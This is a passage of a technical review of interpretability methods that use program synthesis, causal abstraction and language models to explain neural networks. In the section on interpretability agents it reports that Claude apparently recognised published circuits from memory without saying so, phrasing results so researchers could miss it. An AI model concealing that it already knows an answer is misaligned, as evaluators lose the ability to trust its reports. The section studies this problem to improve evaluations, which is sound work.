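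The programs could provide a shared vocabulary. In Llama-3B, a small set of programs accounts for nearly all layers and heads, and simple positional patterns appear in the earliest layers of all four models. A program that describes many heads is more like a library function than one that describes a single head.

### Heads that attend to the first token

Many of these widely shared programs attend mainly to the first token of the text. They fit a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads, especially in its early layers. Researchers call such heads attention sinks. A head has to attend to something even when it has nothing useful to retrieve, and that attention often goes to the first token.

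Describing this surplus raises a program's IoU. Suppose a head gives 90 percent of its attention to the first token and uses the rest to connect verbs with their subjects. A program that always attends to the first token gets an IoU of 0.9/1.1, or 0.82, which is higher than the average for any of the models. But it misses the only part of the head's behaviour that depends on the sentence.

Hayes and colleagues didn't include a baseline that always attends to the first token, which would show how much the programs add to this rule. They do point out that programs in this group can differ considerably in how they treat other tokens, and they acknowledge that many of the highest-scoring programs are not very complex.

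### Replacing heads with programs

A program might have a low IoU because it misses details that the model ignores, or a high IoU despite an error that matters. Hayes and colleagues therefore tested the programs inside the models. While a model processed a text, they replaced a head's attention matrix with the program's prediction and ran the rest of the model as usual. They started with the heads that had the highest IoU and gradually replaced more.

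They call these replacements interchange interventions, although no values come from a second input. The experiment tests whether the model still works with the program in place, not whether the program's intermediate values correspond to anything in the head.

The damage was measured as the increase in perplexity. A model's perplexity is higher when it predicts text less well, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity on TinyStories by an average of 16 percent across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, as from 10 to 11.6.

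For comparison, Hayes and colleagues gave the same heads programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000 percent when they replaced only 5 to 10 percent of the heads, which rules out the possibility that any plausible attention pattern would work. However, the six categories were not cleanly separate. The language model produced them by sorting its own programs, and they failed the paper's check for overlap in all three models.

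Deleting the heads was less harmful than giving them the wrong programs, presumably because a head that attends to the wrong tokens adds misleading information to the residual stream. Deletion is therefore the stricter baseline. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs preserved perplexity better than deletion at every level of replacement tested. In TinyLlama, programs and deletion were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads (176) had been replaced.

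Hayes and colleagues conclude that the first heads to be replaced are mostly attention sinks that the model hardly needs. A program that sends such a head's attention to the first token may describe the head correctly, but a researcher would learn about as much from knowing that the head can be removed.

The same problem affects the results on question answering. On six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, everyday physics, social situations and cause and effect, programs could replace 30 to 40 percent of the models' heads without a significant drop in accuracy. Hayes and colleagues infer that the method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of that many heads.

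The comparison with deletion doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Replacing heads with programs gave nearly the same accuracy as deleting them until about half the heads were affected in GPT-2, and about a third in TinyLlama. GPT-2 would therefore have done about as well on these questions with 30 to 40 percent of its heads deleted as with programs in their place. The best evidence that the programs do useful work comes from Llama-3B, where they outperformed deletion in both kinds of test.

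The benchmarks could also easily have missed a drop of two or three points. Hayes and colleagues used 200 questions from each, so a score of 50 percent has a margin of error of about seven points, and comparing scores on the same questions reduces this uncertainty only somewhat. Larger damage did show up when a quarter of Llama-3B's heads had programs from the wrong category. The model then scored 27.7 percent on HellaSwag and 25.7 percent on ARC-Easy, where guessing among four answers gives about 25 percent.

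### What an attention program leaves out

The programs replace only a head's queries and keys, which determine where it attends. They don't describe what the head writes to the residual stream, which depends on its values and an output matrix. In GPT-2 small, the query and key matrices hold a sixth of each layer's weights, so programs for a quarter of the heads replace about 4 percent of the layers' total weights. The MLP layers are unaffected.

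For example, an induction head makes the model more likely to repeat the token it attends to. Another head with the same attention matrix could make that repetition less likely, yet both heads would have the same program.

The Python programs for GPT-2's 144 heads also work directly from the text, whereas a real head can use the results of earlier layers. Unlike the lines of a D-RASP program, these programs never use each other's results, so someone would still have to work out how the heads interact.

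These limitations don't come from Python. Researchers could show a language model which tokens a head makes more or less likely, and ask for a program that also predicts this. They could let programs for later layers use the outputs of programs for earlier ones. Hayes and colleagues hope to eventually describe whole models this way, and suggest more rounds of refinement with better feedback as a next step.

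### What language models can read from weights

A language model can also examine the weights directly instead of relying on a summary of attention. Takehi and colleagues reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could often tell from the weights alone what small networks had been trained to do. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5, adding control networks, more attempts and grading rules fixed in advance.

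Kundu trained three small language models on Python code, English, and romanized Japanese. Claude received the weights of their middle layers and a Python session to analyse them, but could not run the models. In all 15 attempts, its answer included the attention head that Kundu had measured as copying tokens. This result covers part of what Hayes and colleagues' programs leave out, because recognizing that a head copies tokens requires knowing what it writes.

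Claude did much worse when asked which language each model had been trained on. It answered "English" all 15 times, although only one of the three models had learned from English. In another experiment, with networks trained on simple control problems, 47 of its 56 answers named the standard benchmark that matched the network's number of inputs and outputs. It correctly identified all ten untrained networks as untrained, so it was not inventing structure everywhere. Kundu concludes that Claude can read structures it recognizes, such as attention circuits, but falls back on prior expectations when asked about training data.

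Those expectations also make a language model useful for program search, because they lead it to plausible programs quickly. But the model will produce a plausible program even when there is little evidence about which program is right. Testing on new inputs can expose a wrong guess only if the wrong program and the right one score differently.

### Programs that describe behaviour

Other researchers ask language models to write programs that reproduce a system's behaviour, without examining its internals. *FIND* (2023) is an early benchmark for this. A language model queries a hidden function with inputs it chooses, then describes the function in words and code. Researchers have the function's real code, so they can check the description against it.

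Tey and Jiang, in *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, trained small language models to do this with reinforcement learning, rewarding programs for matching more of a hidden function's outputs. They used 11 hidden functions, including one that classifies triangles. With a fixed set of examples, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model had an average pass rate of 0.91 on new cases, compared with 0.64 for the best untrained version. Training involved up to 800 attempts at each hidden function, so much of this gain may come from additional search.

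Choosing informative inputs was harder. An eight-billion-parameter model that had to choose its own test cases reached only 0.61 after training, up from 0.28. One hidden program converted scores into letter grades, and the models tended to find the right sequence of conditions with the wrong thresholds, such as 90 instead of 93 for an A. Such a program differs from the original only on the few scores between each wrong threshold and the correct one.

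Tey and Jiang also applied the method to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked it whether to buy a house, given the price, floor area and distance to a school. The extracted program recommends a house if it costs less than 150,000, has more than 1,000 square feet and is more than 0.2 distance units from the school. It matched 87 percent of Gemini's answers on new cases. This figure is hard to judge because they don't report how often Gemini's answer was no. If 87 percent of its answers were no, a program that always outputs no would do equally well.

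Their other program predicts which of two numbers Gemini will call its favourite. It always chooses the second and was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a random guess. Tey and Jiang don't claim that either program describes Gemini's internal steps. They suggest using such programs as hypotheses for researchers who can look inside a model.

Wrong answers are especially useful for finding these hypotheses, because programs that give the same right answers can go wrong in different ways. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses errors that people and language models made on puzzles with coloured grids. A language model receives a correct program for the puzzle and a wrong answer, and edits lines of the program until it should produce that answer. An edit that explains a person's errors on several puzzles is a good candidate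 for what that person misunderstood.

Here the language model has to write in a DSL, so a model can propose programs without using a general-purpose language. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) likewise uses a small language to describe features, which are patterns of activation inside a language model. Its primitives cover exact tokens, forms of a word and categories of meaning, and a modifier can restrict any of them to a context. According to the paper, consistency and conciseness are advantages of this language, and researchers will probably add primitives as they learn more about features.

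A small language also makes it possible to check how thoroughly the language model searched. In the study of puzzle errors, the researchers separately enumerated every way to change a correct program with one edit, using four kinds of edit. If one of those edits reproduces a wrong answer that the language model could not explain, the vocabulary was sufficient and the model's search missed the explanation.

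## Whether learned vocabularies remove researchers' assumptions

DreamCoder arrived at fold and unfold although nobody had supplied either function, and Claude wrote programs for attention heads without a list of permitted operations. Supporters of learned vocabularies can cite these results as evidence that researchers no longer need to guess which operations a network uses, though researchers still decided what each system started from and what it saw. Those choices may do less harm than choosing the operations directly, or may be easier to vary.

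| Where a choice enters | Example | What the search could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Base language | DreamCoder's Lisp-like primitives | Programs that are very long in these primitives |
| Corpus | Programs from networks that sort and copy | Functions that only other networks use |
| Variables and tokens shown to the search | The integers and bits in MIPS | Continuous quantities |
| Prompt | Hints about what attention heads do | Patterns that nobody suggested |
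| Human-written code | A language model's training data | Algorithms that programmers rarely write |

In their study of attention heads, Hayes and colleagues chose the text, decided how much of each attention matrix Claude saw, and wrote a prompt that suggests positional and syntactic patterns. Many of the resulting programs describe such patterns. The heads may work this way, but the prompt would have pushed the programs in this direction even if they didn't.

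The hints affect which programs Claude writes but not how well each program fits, so scoring limits their effect. If a head followed a rule based on word frequency, for example, Claude might never propose that rule, and the best program based on grammar would be selected despite a mediocre score. This makes mediocre scores hard to interpret. Hayes and colleagues attribute the poor fit of BERT's programs to its more complex attention patterns, but a lack of suitable candidates would have produced the same result.

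Researchers could test this by rerunning the study without the hints, or with hints about meaning instead of grammar. This would be cheap because the original programs cost little. If the same kinds of program still scored best, the original hints could not explain their success.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The standard reply to worries about the base language is a theorem that Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin discovered independently in the 1960s. Let K_A(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program in language A that produces x, where x could be a table of a network's outputs. The invariance theorem states that for any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that

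K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

for every x. The proof is short. Someone writes an interpreter for B in language A, which is a program that can run any program written in B. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest B program gives an A program that produces x. The constant c is the length of the interpreter, and it doesn't depend on x. The same argument works in the other direction, with a different constant.

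The choice of language therefore hardly affects the length of a long program. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, a program of a million bits grows by at most 1 percent in the other language. But people extract programs to read them, so they want short ones. The expression for the induction head took 33 bits, and the theorem guarantees only that an equivalent in the other language takes no more than 10,033 bits.

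The actual difference is usually much smaller, because a program rarely needs a whole interpreter, only definitions of the operations that the other language lacks. Even so, a few bits can change which program a search reports. Suppose two programs, P and Q, both reproduce a network's outputs. In language A, P takes 30 bits and Q takes 45, while in language B the lengths are reversed. If each program's prior probability is 2 to the power of minus its length, P is 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times as probable as Q under A, and the ratio is reversed under B. This is consistent with the theorem whenever c is at least 15 in both directions. More input-output examples won't change these ratios if P and Q agree on every input.

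Library learning reduces the influence of the base language on total length. If a missing function takes 60 bits to define and 100 programs use it, the definition adds 0.6 bits per program. But the learner first has to solve some tasks without the function. Writing it out within a program adds 60 bits, which multiplies the number of candidates by about 10¹⁸, so the learner may never find the programs from which it could learn the function. The theorem concerns how short programs can be and does not limit how long it takes to find them.

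### One library learner and three base languages

*MathDSL* (Anupam, Bowers and colleagues, 2024) ran DreamCoder with different base languages to solve the same set of linear equations, 198 for training and 86 for testing. DreamCoder used Stitch to learn its library.

Anupam and colleagues designed one of the languages, MathDSL, for this kind of search. Its primitives rearrange an equation, apply arithmetic to both sides, or select a part of it to work on. Arithmetic operations can use only expressions that already occur in the equation, so the search doesn't have to try arbitrary numbers.

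The other two came from earlier systems. ConPoLe solves equations one step at a time and uses reinforcement learning to learn which step to take next. Its possible steps, such as applying a single rule of algebra, became the primitives of ConPoLeDSL. Another system, Lemma, found 15 useful combinations of these steps by examining ConPoLe's solutions. LemmaDSL contains both the steps and the combinations.

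| Base language | Training equations solved | Test equations solved |
|---|---|---|
| MathDSL | 91.9% | 90.7% |
| LemmaDSL | 31.8% | 34.9% |
| ConPoLeDSL | 7.1% | 10.5% |

DreamCoder solved 78 of the test equations with one base language and nine with another, ConPoLeDSL, with nothing else changed. ConPoLeDSL had the operations needed, since ConPoLe solved 83.7 percent of the test equations using the same steps. However, ConPoLe had trained on about a million equations, and it only has to choose one step at a time, while DreamCoder has to find the whole solution as a single program. Anupam and colleagues explain that each primitive in ConPoLeDSL makes a small change, so complete solutions are long and hard to find. DreamCoder therefore has few solutions to compress and little from which to learn better functions.

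The 15 combinations in LemmaDSL more than tripled the number of test equations DreamCoder solved, so learned functions can partly make up for a poor base language. But it still solved far fewer than the version with primitives that people designed for it.

The base language also affected the solutions that DreamCoder did find. Anupam and colleagues measured how much the equation's size changed over the steps of each solution, counting at least one unit per step. By this measure, solutions in MathDSL were on average 49 percent more concise than ConPoLe's, and solutions in ConPoLeDSL were 136 percent less concise. The ConPoLeDSL average is based on at most nine equations.

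If these had been programs for neural networks, a researcher who used ConPoLeDSL might have concluded that most of the networks had no simple algorithm. Trying a second base language would have exposed the mistake. Researchers who report a learned library could routinely run the learner from two base languages and check which functions it learns from both.

### Priors and proposals

A language model's biases can affect a search for programs through the prior distribution or the proposal distribution. The prior, P(m), is the probability of each program m before researchers look at the data. The proposal, Q(m), is the probability that the search suggests m on a given attempt. A biased prior changes which program the search selects, but a biased proposal need not do so if researchers correct for it.

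By Bayes' rule, the probability of a program given data x is proportional to

P(x | m) · P(m)

where P(x | m) is the probability of the data if m is right. To estimate these probabilities from proposed programs, researchers can give each proposal the weight

w(m) = P(x | m) · P(m) / Q(m)

The more often the language model generates a program m, the less weight m receives each time. On average, the total weight for m is Q(m) · w(m), in which Q(m) cancels.

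Suppose two programs have equal prior probability, and the data are four times as probable under the second as under the first. The second program should then have a probability of 80 percent. Now suppose a language model proposes the first program 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent. If researchers weight the proposals only by how well they fit the data, the first program gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the second gets 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so the second program's probability is only 31 percent. Dividing each total by the program's proposal probability gives 1 and 4, which brings the second program back to 80 percent.

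After reweighting, the bias only slows the search, since a program that the language model rarely proposes takes many attempts to appear. Reweighting works only if the language model has some chance of proposing every program that could be right, because researchers cannot reweight a program that never appears.

### Model discovery in 2026

Two recent methods use a language model to write scientific simulators, programs that produce data like those from an experiment. Both methods show how difficult the correction is in practice.

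Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026) introduced ModelSMC in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*. The method keeps a population of programs, copies those that fit the data well, drops those that fit badly, and uses a language model to revise the rest. Wahl and colleagues derive the exact weight for each revised program, which includes the ratio of prior to proposal probability. They leave this ratio out because they cannot calculate the proposal probability, which is how likely the language model was to write that program given its instructions and all the feedback it had received.

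ModelSMC thus weights programs only by how well they fit. Wahl and colleagues justify this by defining the prior as the language model's own tendency to write each program. The ratio would equal one if the language model proposed programs at exactly these rates, but the feedback changes what it proposes, so the ratio isn't exactly one. Defining the prior this way also makes the language model's preferences part of the answer, so the correction can no longer remove them.

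Wahl and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the method converges to the right probabilities as the population grows. One condition is that the language model can propose every program with some probability of being right. They say that nobody can verify this condition formally. If it fails, the method converges to the right probabilities among only the programs the language model can propose, and it never finds the others, however large the population grows.

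A test without a language model shows that ModelSMC's selection step works. Wahl and colleagues replaced the language model with uniform random draws from a fixed list of 20 candidates. The correct candidate grew to as much as 80 percent of the population, and the continuing random proposals kept its share from going higher.

The same method, run with a language model, searched for mechanisms missing from a standard simulator of nerve cells. In nine of ten runs, the top-ranked type of extension added a slow potassium current. This is good evidence that the result wasn't due to chance in a single run, but weaker evidence that it wasn't due to the language model's biases, because all ten runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6. In another experiment, Wahl and colleagues removed a hormone mechanism from a kidney simulator, and the method recovered something close to the original. Other researchers had published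 that simulator in 2022, so Claude may have already learned about the mechanism in training.

Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference*, makes a more limited claim. His method also revises programs over several rounds, but he treats those rounds only as a way to collect good candidates. The method then compares the candidates in the final pool by how well they explain the data, so the resulting probabilities apply to this pool and not to all possible programs.

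This makes it easier to tell whether the right model was never proposed or was proposed but not distinguished from the alternatives. In one experiment, the data came from a simulated epidemic with a delay between exposure and becoming infectious. The method identified a model with this delay in only five of ten runs, although the language model had proposed one in every initial pool. The delay barely changes the epidemic curve, and with ten noisy measurements the comparison often favored a simpler model without it.

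In his prompt, Mishra-Sharma asks for at least one minimal model and states a preference for simplicity. He notes that this affects which programs Claude proposes, not how the method scores them. He is right, but the prompt can still affect the answer when the data are weak. In an experiment on dark matter, the images came from simulated galaxies with an average of 35 small clumps of dark matter each. With four images, candidates with very different numbers of clumps explained the data about equally well. The comparison favoured those with the fewest clumps, which the prompt had guaranteed would be available, and the method estimated 4 ± 2 clumps. With 20 images, it estimated 36 ± 10.

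The language model's judgement also affects the score directly, because Claude specifies a plausible range for every parameter. A program with badly chosen ranges scores lower than one with better ranges. Mishra-Sharma therefore warns that the comparison does not separate how well a program fits the data from how well its ranges were chosen.

Researchers who extract programs from networks could avoid some of these problems by choosing an explicit prior, such as one based on program length in a stated language. They would collect candidates from a language model, remove duplicates and score each distinct program once, so how often the model proposed a program would not affect its score. They would still have to choose the language, and that choice can reverse the ranking of short programs. But they could easily score the same candidates in a second language and see whether the top-ranked program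 changes.

### When the language model may already know the answer

A language model's training data also include interpretability papers, so a model tested on rediscovering published mechanisms can do well by remembering them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1.

They took six circuit analyses from earlier papers. A circuit is the set of attention heads and MLP layers that a network uses for a task. In the best-known task, indirect object identification, the network has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other tasks included predicting the last letter of an acronym and keeping track of which object is in which box. Four of the six circuits came from versions of GPT-2.

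The agent received a list of each circuit's components and had to work out what each one does. It could look at attention patterns, translate internal vectors into likely next tokens, and run activation patching on inputs it wrote itself. Claude then grouped components with the same function. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's descriptions matched those in the original papers.

The agent's results were competitive with the published analyses, though usually not identical to them. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 for each analysis of a component. But Claude did about as well when it answered in a single response from a fixed set of experimental results. The comparison gave no credit for designing better experiments.

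Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude what it knew about the indirect object circuit, without letting it run any experiments. It listed the individual heads and their functions. During the analysis, it had not mentioned recognizing the task, and most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper, so a researcher reading its reports could easily have missed that it knew the answer. For the task with objects in boxes, Claude didn't claim to know the paper but guessed an algorithm similar to the published one. Few circuits have been studied in detail, and their components tend to have similar functions, so educated guesses often succeed.

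To find out how much Claude relied on the experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with shuffled versions. Accuracy on the indirect object task changed little until the shuffled results made up more than 70 percent of the mixture, and then dropped substantially, so memory alone cannot explain Claude's performance. Its resistance to smaller amounts of noise could come from memory or from patterns still visible in the data.

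The published analyses were not fully reliable either. One paper had described a head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. An agent that repeated the published description would have scored higher than one that noticed the discrepancy.

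### An evaluation without human descriptions

Haklay and colleagues propose an evaluation that doesn't use published answers. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should barely change the network's predictions. To measure the distance between any two heads, they swap the heads' query and key weights, separately swap the weights that determine what the heads write, and average the two effects.

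In a good grouping, heads are close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. The table gives the average scores for five of the tasks. The random groupings have the same group sizes as those the systems produced.

| Task | Published grouping | Agent | Random grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects (GPT-2 small) | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.28 |
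| Indirect objects (Pythia-160M) | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| Coloured objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.28 |
| Objects in boxes | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.24 |

The agent grouped heads better than chance in every task, but worse on average than the human researchers did. In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more closely with the published ones.

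The score depends on the network's behaviour, so an agent cannot raise it by using familiar terminology. But it evaluates only the grouping, so an agent that grouped three heads correctly and then misdescribed what they do would keep the same score. An agent that remembered the published groups would still benefit from them. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and acknowledge that it doesn't solve all the problems they found.

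Memorization is less of a concern for Hayes and colleagues' attention programs, because each program had to predict attention on new sentences. For larger mechanisms, a good test would use networks whose algorithms nobody has published. Researchers could train such networks on newly invented tasks, or compile them from programs with a tool like Tracr, so that they know the correct answer but the language model doesn't.

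### The same debate in cognitive modelling

Psychologists also write programs to explain behaviour they can only partly observe. A cognitive model predicts a person's next choice from earlier choices and rewards, using quantities such as a learning rate. Researchers have usually written these models by hand, but some now hope language models will find mechanisms they would not have considered themselves.

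Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, built DisCo, a system that uses a language model to revise programs repeatedly. They started some searches from a standard model written by researchers and others from a minimal model with no assumptions about the task. The table shows how well the resulting programs predicted new participants' choices, averaged over five runs for each kind of search. The score is BIC, which penalizes extra parameters, and lower values are better.

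| Task | Researchers' model | Search from a minimal model | Search from the researchers' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 257.9 | 240.5 | 221.2 |
| Learning | 76.1 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| Memory | 61.8 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

On average, the searches improved on the researchers' models in all three tasks, but the starting point affected the models they found. Starting from the researchers' model led to considerably better results in the planning task and slightly worse results in the other two, perhaps because it kept the search close to a less suitable structure.

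DisCo also found an explanation that differed from the researchers' own. In the learning task, participants had to notice when the best option changed. The standard model attributes differences between people to how strongly they react to good and bad outcomes. DisCo's program has a single learning rate and lets the value of unchosen options fade. It predicts that the longer people have ignored an option, the slower they will be to return to it, which an experiment could test.

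Kwon and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt one at a time in the planning task. The average score stayed between 219.8 and 224.6, compared with 221.2 for the full prompt, and most differences were within normal variation between runs. This suggests that prompts may matter less than starting models when a system scores and revises many candidates. The result doesn't show that the hints in the attention study were harmless, because the removed parts were general instructions and each attention program was revised only once.

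The constraints that researchers wrote mattered more. DisCo rejects programs that behave randomly or that use the choice they are supposed to predict. Giving the search more freedom by dropping these checks and a step that removes redundant parameters improved the average score in the planning task from 221 to 158, but scores varied widely between runs. The accepted programs were also worse explanations, since up to 17.8 percent behaved randomly and up to 2.5 percent used the choice itself. Kwon and colleagues conclude that some of the best scores were probably artificial.

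*Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026) is optimistic about such systems, and several of its authors helped develop an earlier one. But they expect researchers to remain responsible for the language in which models are written, the constraints on the models and the tests used to choose between them. They acknowledge that searches with language models inherit biases from training data and that symbolic regression is less general, and they suggest combining the two. They also want language models to propose experiments, but warn that the language for describing experiments limits what such a system can find: "No search procedure can discover what the representation forbids." They therefore say researchers should look for the failures of that language and keep expanding it. The same reasoning applies to the vocabulary of a program search.

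### Replacing a hypothesis with a structural assumption

A more radical way to avoid researchers' hypotheses is to learn the high-level model directly from a network's activations, as Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) do in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*. They use no candidate program or language model, and instead assume that the network's causal links have a simple structure.

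Let A be a table in which Aᵢⱼ = 1 if neuron i directly influences neuron j, and 0 otherwise. If five neurons each influence the same five later neurons, the table contains 25 links. One hidden factor between the two groups can replace them with ten links, five going in and five coming out. The table has low Boolean rank if a small number of such factors accounts for all its links:

Aᵢⱼ = 1 exactly when Qᵢₖ = 1 and Rⱼₖ = 1 for some factor k

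Here Q records which neurons feed each factor, and R records which neurons each factor influences. Saulus and colleagues prove that if a network has this structure, the smaller model made up of the factors is a causal abstraction of the network. The factors replace the variables that an expert would otherwise have to propose.

Different sets of factors could still produce the same links. To rule this out, Saulus and colleagues add an "anchor" assumption, which requires each factor to have at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one that no other factor influences. These neurons' connections then reveal the factor's connections, and only one set of factors fits the table. Researchers don't need to know in advance which neurons are the anchors.

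Saulus and colleagues tested the method on artificial systems whose factors they knew. They expected to recover the factors, up to a change of scale, when the functions into the factors, the functions out of them, or both were linear. The average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83 in these cases and 0.63 when both sets of functions were nonlinear. These correlations overstate how well the method recovered the factors, because learned factors that had been randomly mixed together still reached about 0.6 in the experiments where they checked this.

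It is unclear how often trained networks satisfy the assumptions. In one of the networks that Geiger, Harding and Icard describe, researchers could find a variable only along directions that each involved many neurons. The assumptions allow a factor to depend on many neurons, but if several variables share all their neurons, none of them has an anchor. In a fully connected network, nearly every neuron also influences every neuron in the next layer to some degree, and the method has to ignore most of these links. Saulus and colleagues let users set how sparse the result should be, based on what they already know about the system.

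Researchers also have to choose the number of factors and find out what each one means. Saulus and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a number is divisible by 6, which people usually do by checking divisibility by 2 and by 3. They set the number of factors to three and compared the learned factors with concepts they had chosen, including divisibility by 2, 3 and 6 and the sum of the digits. If a factor matched none of these, someone would have to think of another concept before giving the factor a meaningful name in a program.

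## Whether a program that fits has found the mechanism

A larger vocabulary is more likely to include the right program, but it also includes more wrong programs that fit the data. Suppose a network takes four bits, and researchers know its output on nine of the 16 possible inputs. If the vocabulary can express only parity rules, which report whether some chosen bits include an odd number of 1s, at most one rule fits, because any two of these rules agree on only eight of the 16 inputs. Python, or a vocabulary with just "and", "or" and "not", can express every function of four bits, and 128 of these functions match the nine known outputs.

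Once all 16 outputs are known, only one function fits them, but many programs compute that function, and their intermediate values can differ. A program that fits the data may therefore fail on untested inputs, or it may produce the right outputs through different intermediate steps from the network's. Researchers have to look inside the network to find the second kind of error, because behavioural tests can expose only the first.

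### Two programs for parity

Geiger and colleagues describe two small circuits that both check whether four bits contain an even number of 1s. They use the operation XNOR, which returns 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. Written as programs, the circuits are:

```
Program A:  left   = xnor(a1, a2)
            right  = xnor(a3, a4)
            output = xnor(left, right)

Program B:  left   = xnor(a1, a2)
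            all    = xnor(xnor(a1, a2), xnor(a3, a4))
            output = all
```

The programs agree on all 16 inputs, but program B never uses the variable "left". One interchange intervention distinguishes them. On the input 0000, "left" is 1 and both programs return 1. If an experimenter runs 0000 but sets "left" to 0, its value on 1000, program A returns 0 and program B still returns 1.

This test works only if the experimenter changes "left" and nothing else. Geiger and colleagues show that program B can be translated into program A by replacing the variable "all" with a new one, right = xnor(left, all). On every input, "right" equals xnor(a3, a4), so program B now appears to contain every variable in program A. But setting "left" to 0 while holding "right" at 1 forces "all", which is program B's answer, to change from 1 to 0, just as the output does in program A. The swap succeeds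 because the translation changes the answer directly, even though program B still doesn't use "left".

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states the general problem that exact agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable.

### Counting the explanations that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations of a single network pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The network is small enough for a nearly exhaustive search.

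They first looked for circuits, here meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR after everything else is deleted, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the logic gates that each neuron could represent. Suppose a neuron computes a + b, so that its value is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron represents "a or b" if 1 and 2 both count as "true", and "a and b" if only 2 does. The circuits had an average of 536 such interpretations, or 45,543 in total.

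Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two programs for XOR:

(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

When both bits are 1, "a or b" in the first program is true, while both bracketed parts of the second are false. The researchers searched for groups of neurons that could hold each program's intermediate values and tested every candidate with interchange interventions. Both programs passed with perfect accuracy. Altogether, there were 159 ways to match one of the programs to the network.

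They repeated the experiment with other logic gates and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between programs and neurons rose from eight to 3,700. These medians leave out networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

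Even a small vocabulary allowed many programs to fit the same behavior. With only "and", "or" and "not", there were 56 ways to write XOR using at most three levels of operations. Adding primitives can only increase the number of candidates.

The totals overstate the uncertainty about the algorithm because they count the same program in two groups of neurons as two explanations. XOR is also an unusually easy test to pass. Ignoring small amounts of noise, it has four inputs and so 16 ordered pairs for swaps, compared with a million for adding three digits. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four. But the problem remained on a more realistic task, telling handwritten 0s from 1s, where the last few layers of the network alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output.

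Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If researchers only want to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be enough. A claim that the network computes "a or b" on the way to its answer needs stronger support. Looking for the simplest explanation did not provide that support in these experiments, because it did not narrow the candidates to one.

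### Alignment maps without restrictions

The number of programs that pass also depends on which mappings researchers allow from the network's activations to a program's variables. Distributed alignment search allows only rotations of a layer's coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines mappings without this restriction.

Let h be the vector of activations in a layer. An alignment map φ turns h into another vector of the same length, and an inverse map φ⁻¹ turns it back. To swap a variable, the experimenter applies φ to the vectors from two inputs, copies the entries assigned to that variable from one to the other, applies φ⁻¹ and lets the network continue. Sutter and colleagues prove that for any network and any program for its task, some φ makes every such swap agree with the program. They make five assumptions:

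1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different vectors.
3. In every layer, there is some vector that leads to each possible output.
4. The network's neurons can be grouped to match the order of the program's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, the vector contains enough information to identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated φ can compute what the program would return after the swap. Under the third assumption, some vector makes the network return that answer, and φ⁻¹ can supply that vector. The network's own algorithm is then irrelevant, because the map computes the program's answer.

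Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. In one experiment, language models from the Pythia family had to name the person who receives something, a task called indirect object identification. The proposed program has one internal variable, which records whether the names, including the answer, occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a neural network as the alignment map, this program matched models of every size perfectly, even when their weights were still random. It also matched two small models that never learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

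One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which the theorem does not cover. In the same experiment, linear maps came close to perfect agreement only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. But there is evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, which linear maps would miss. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

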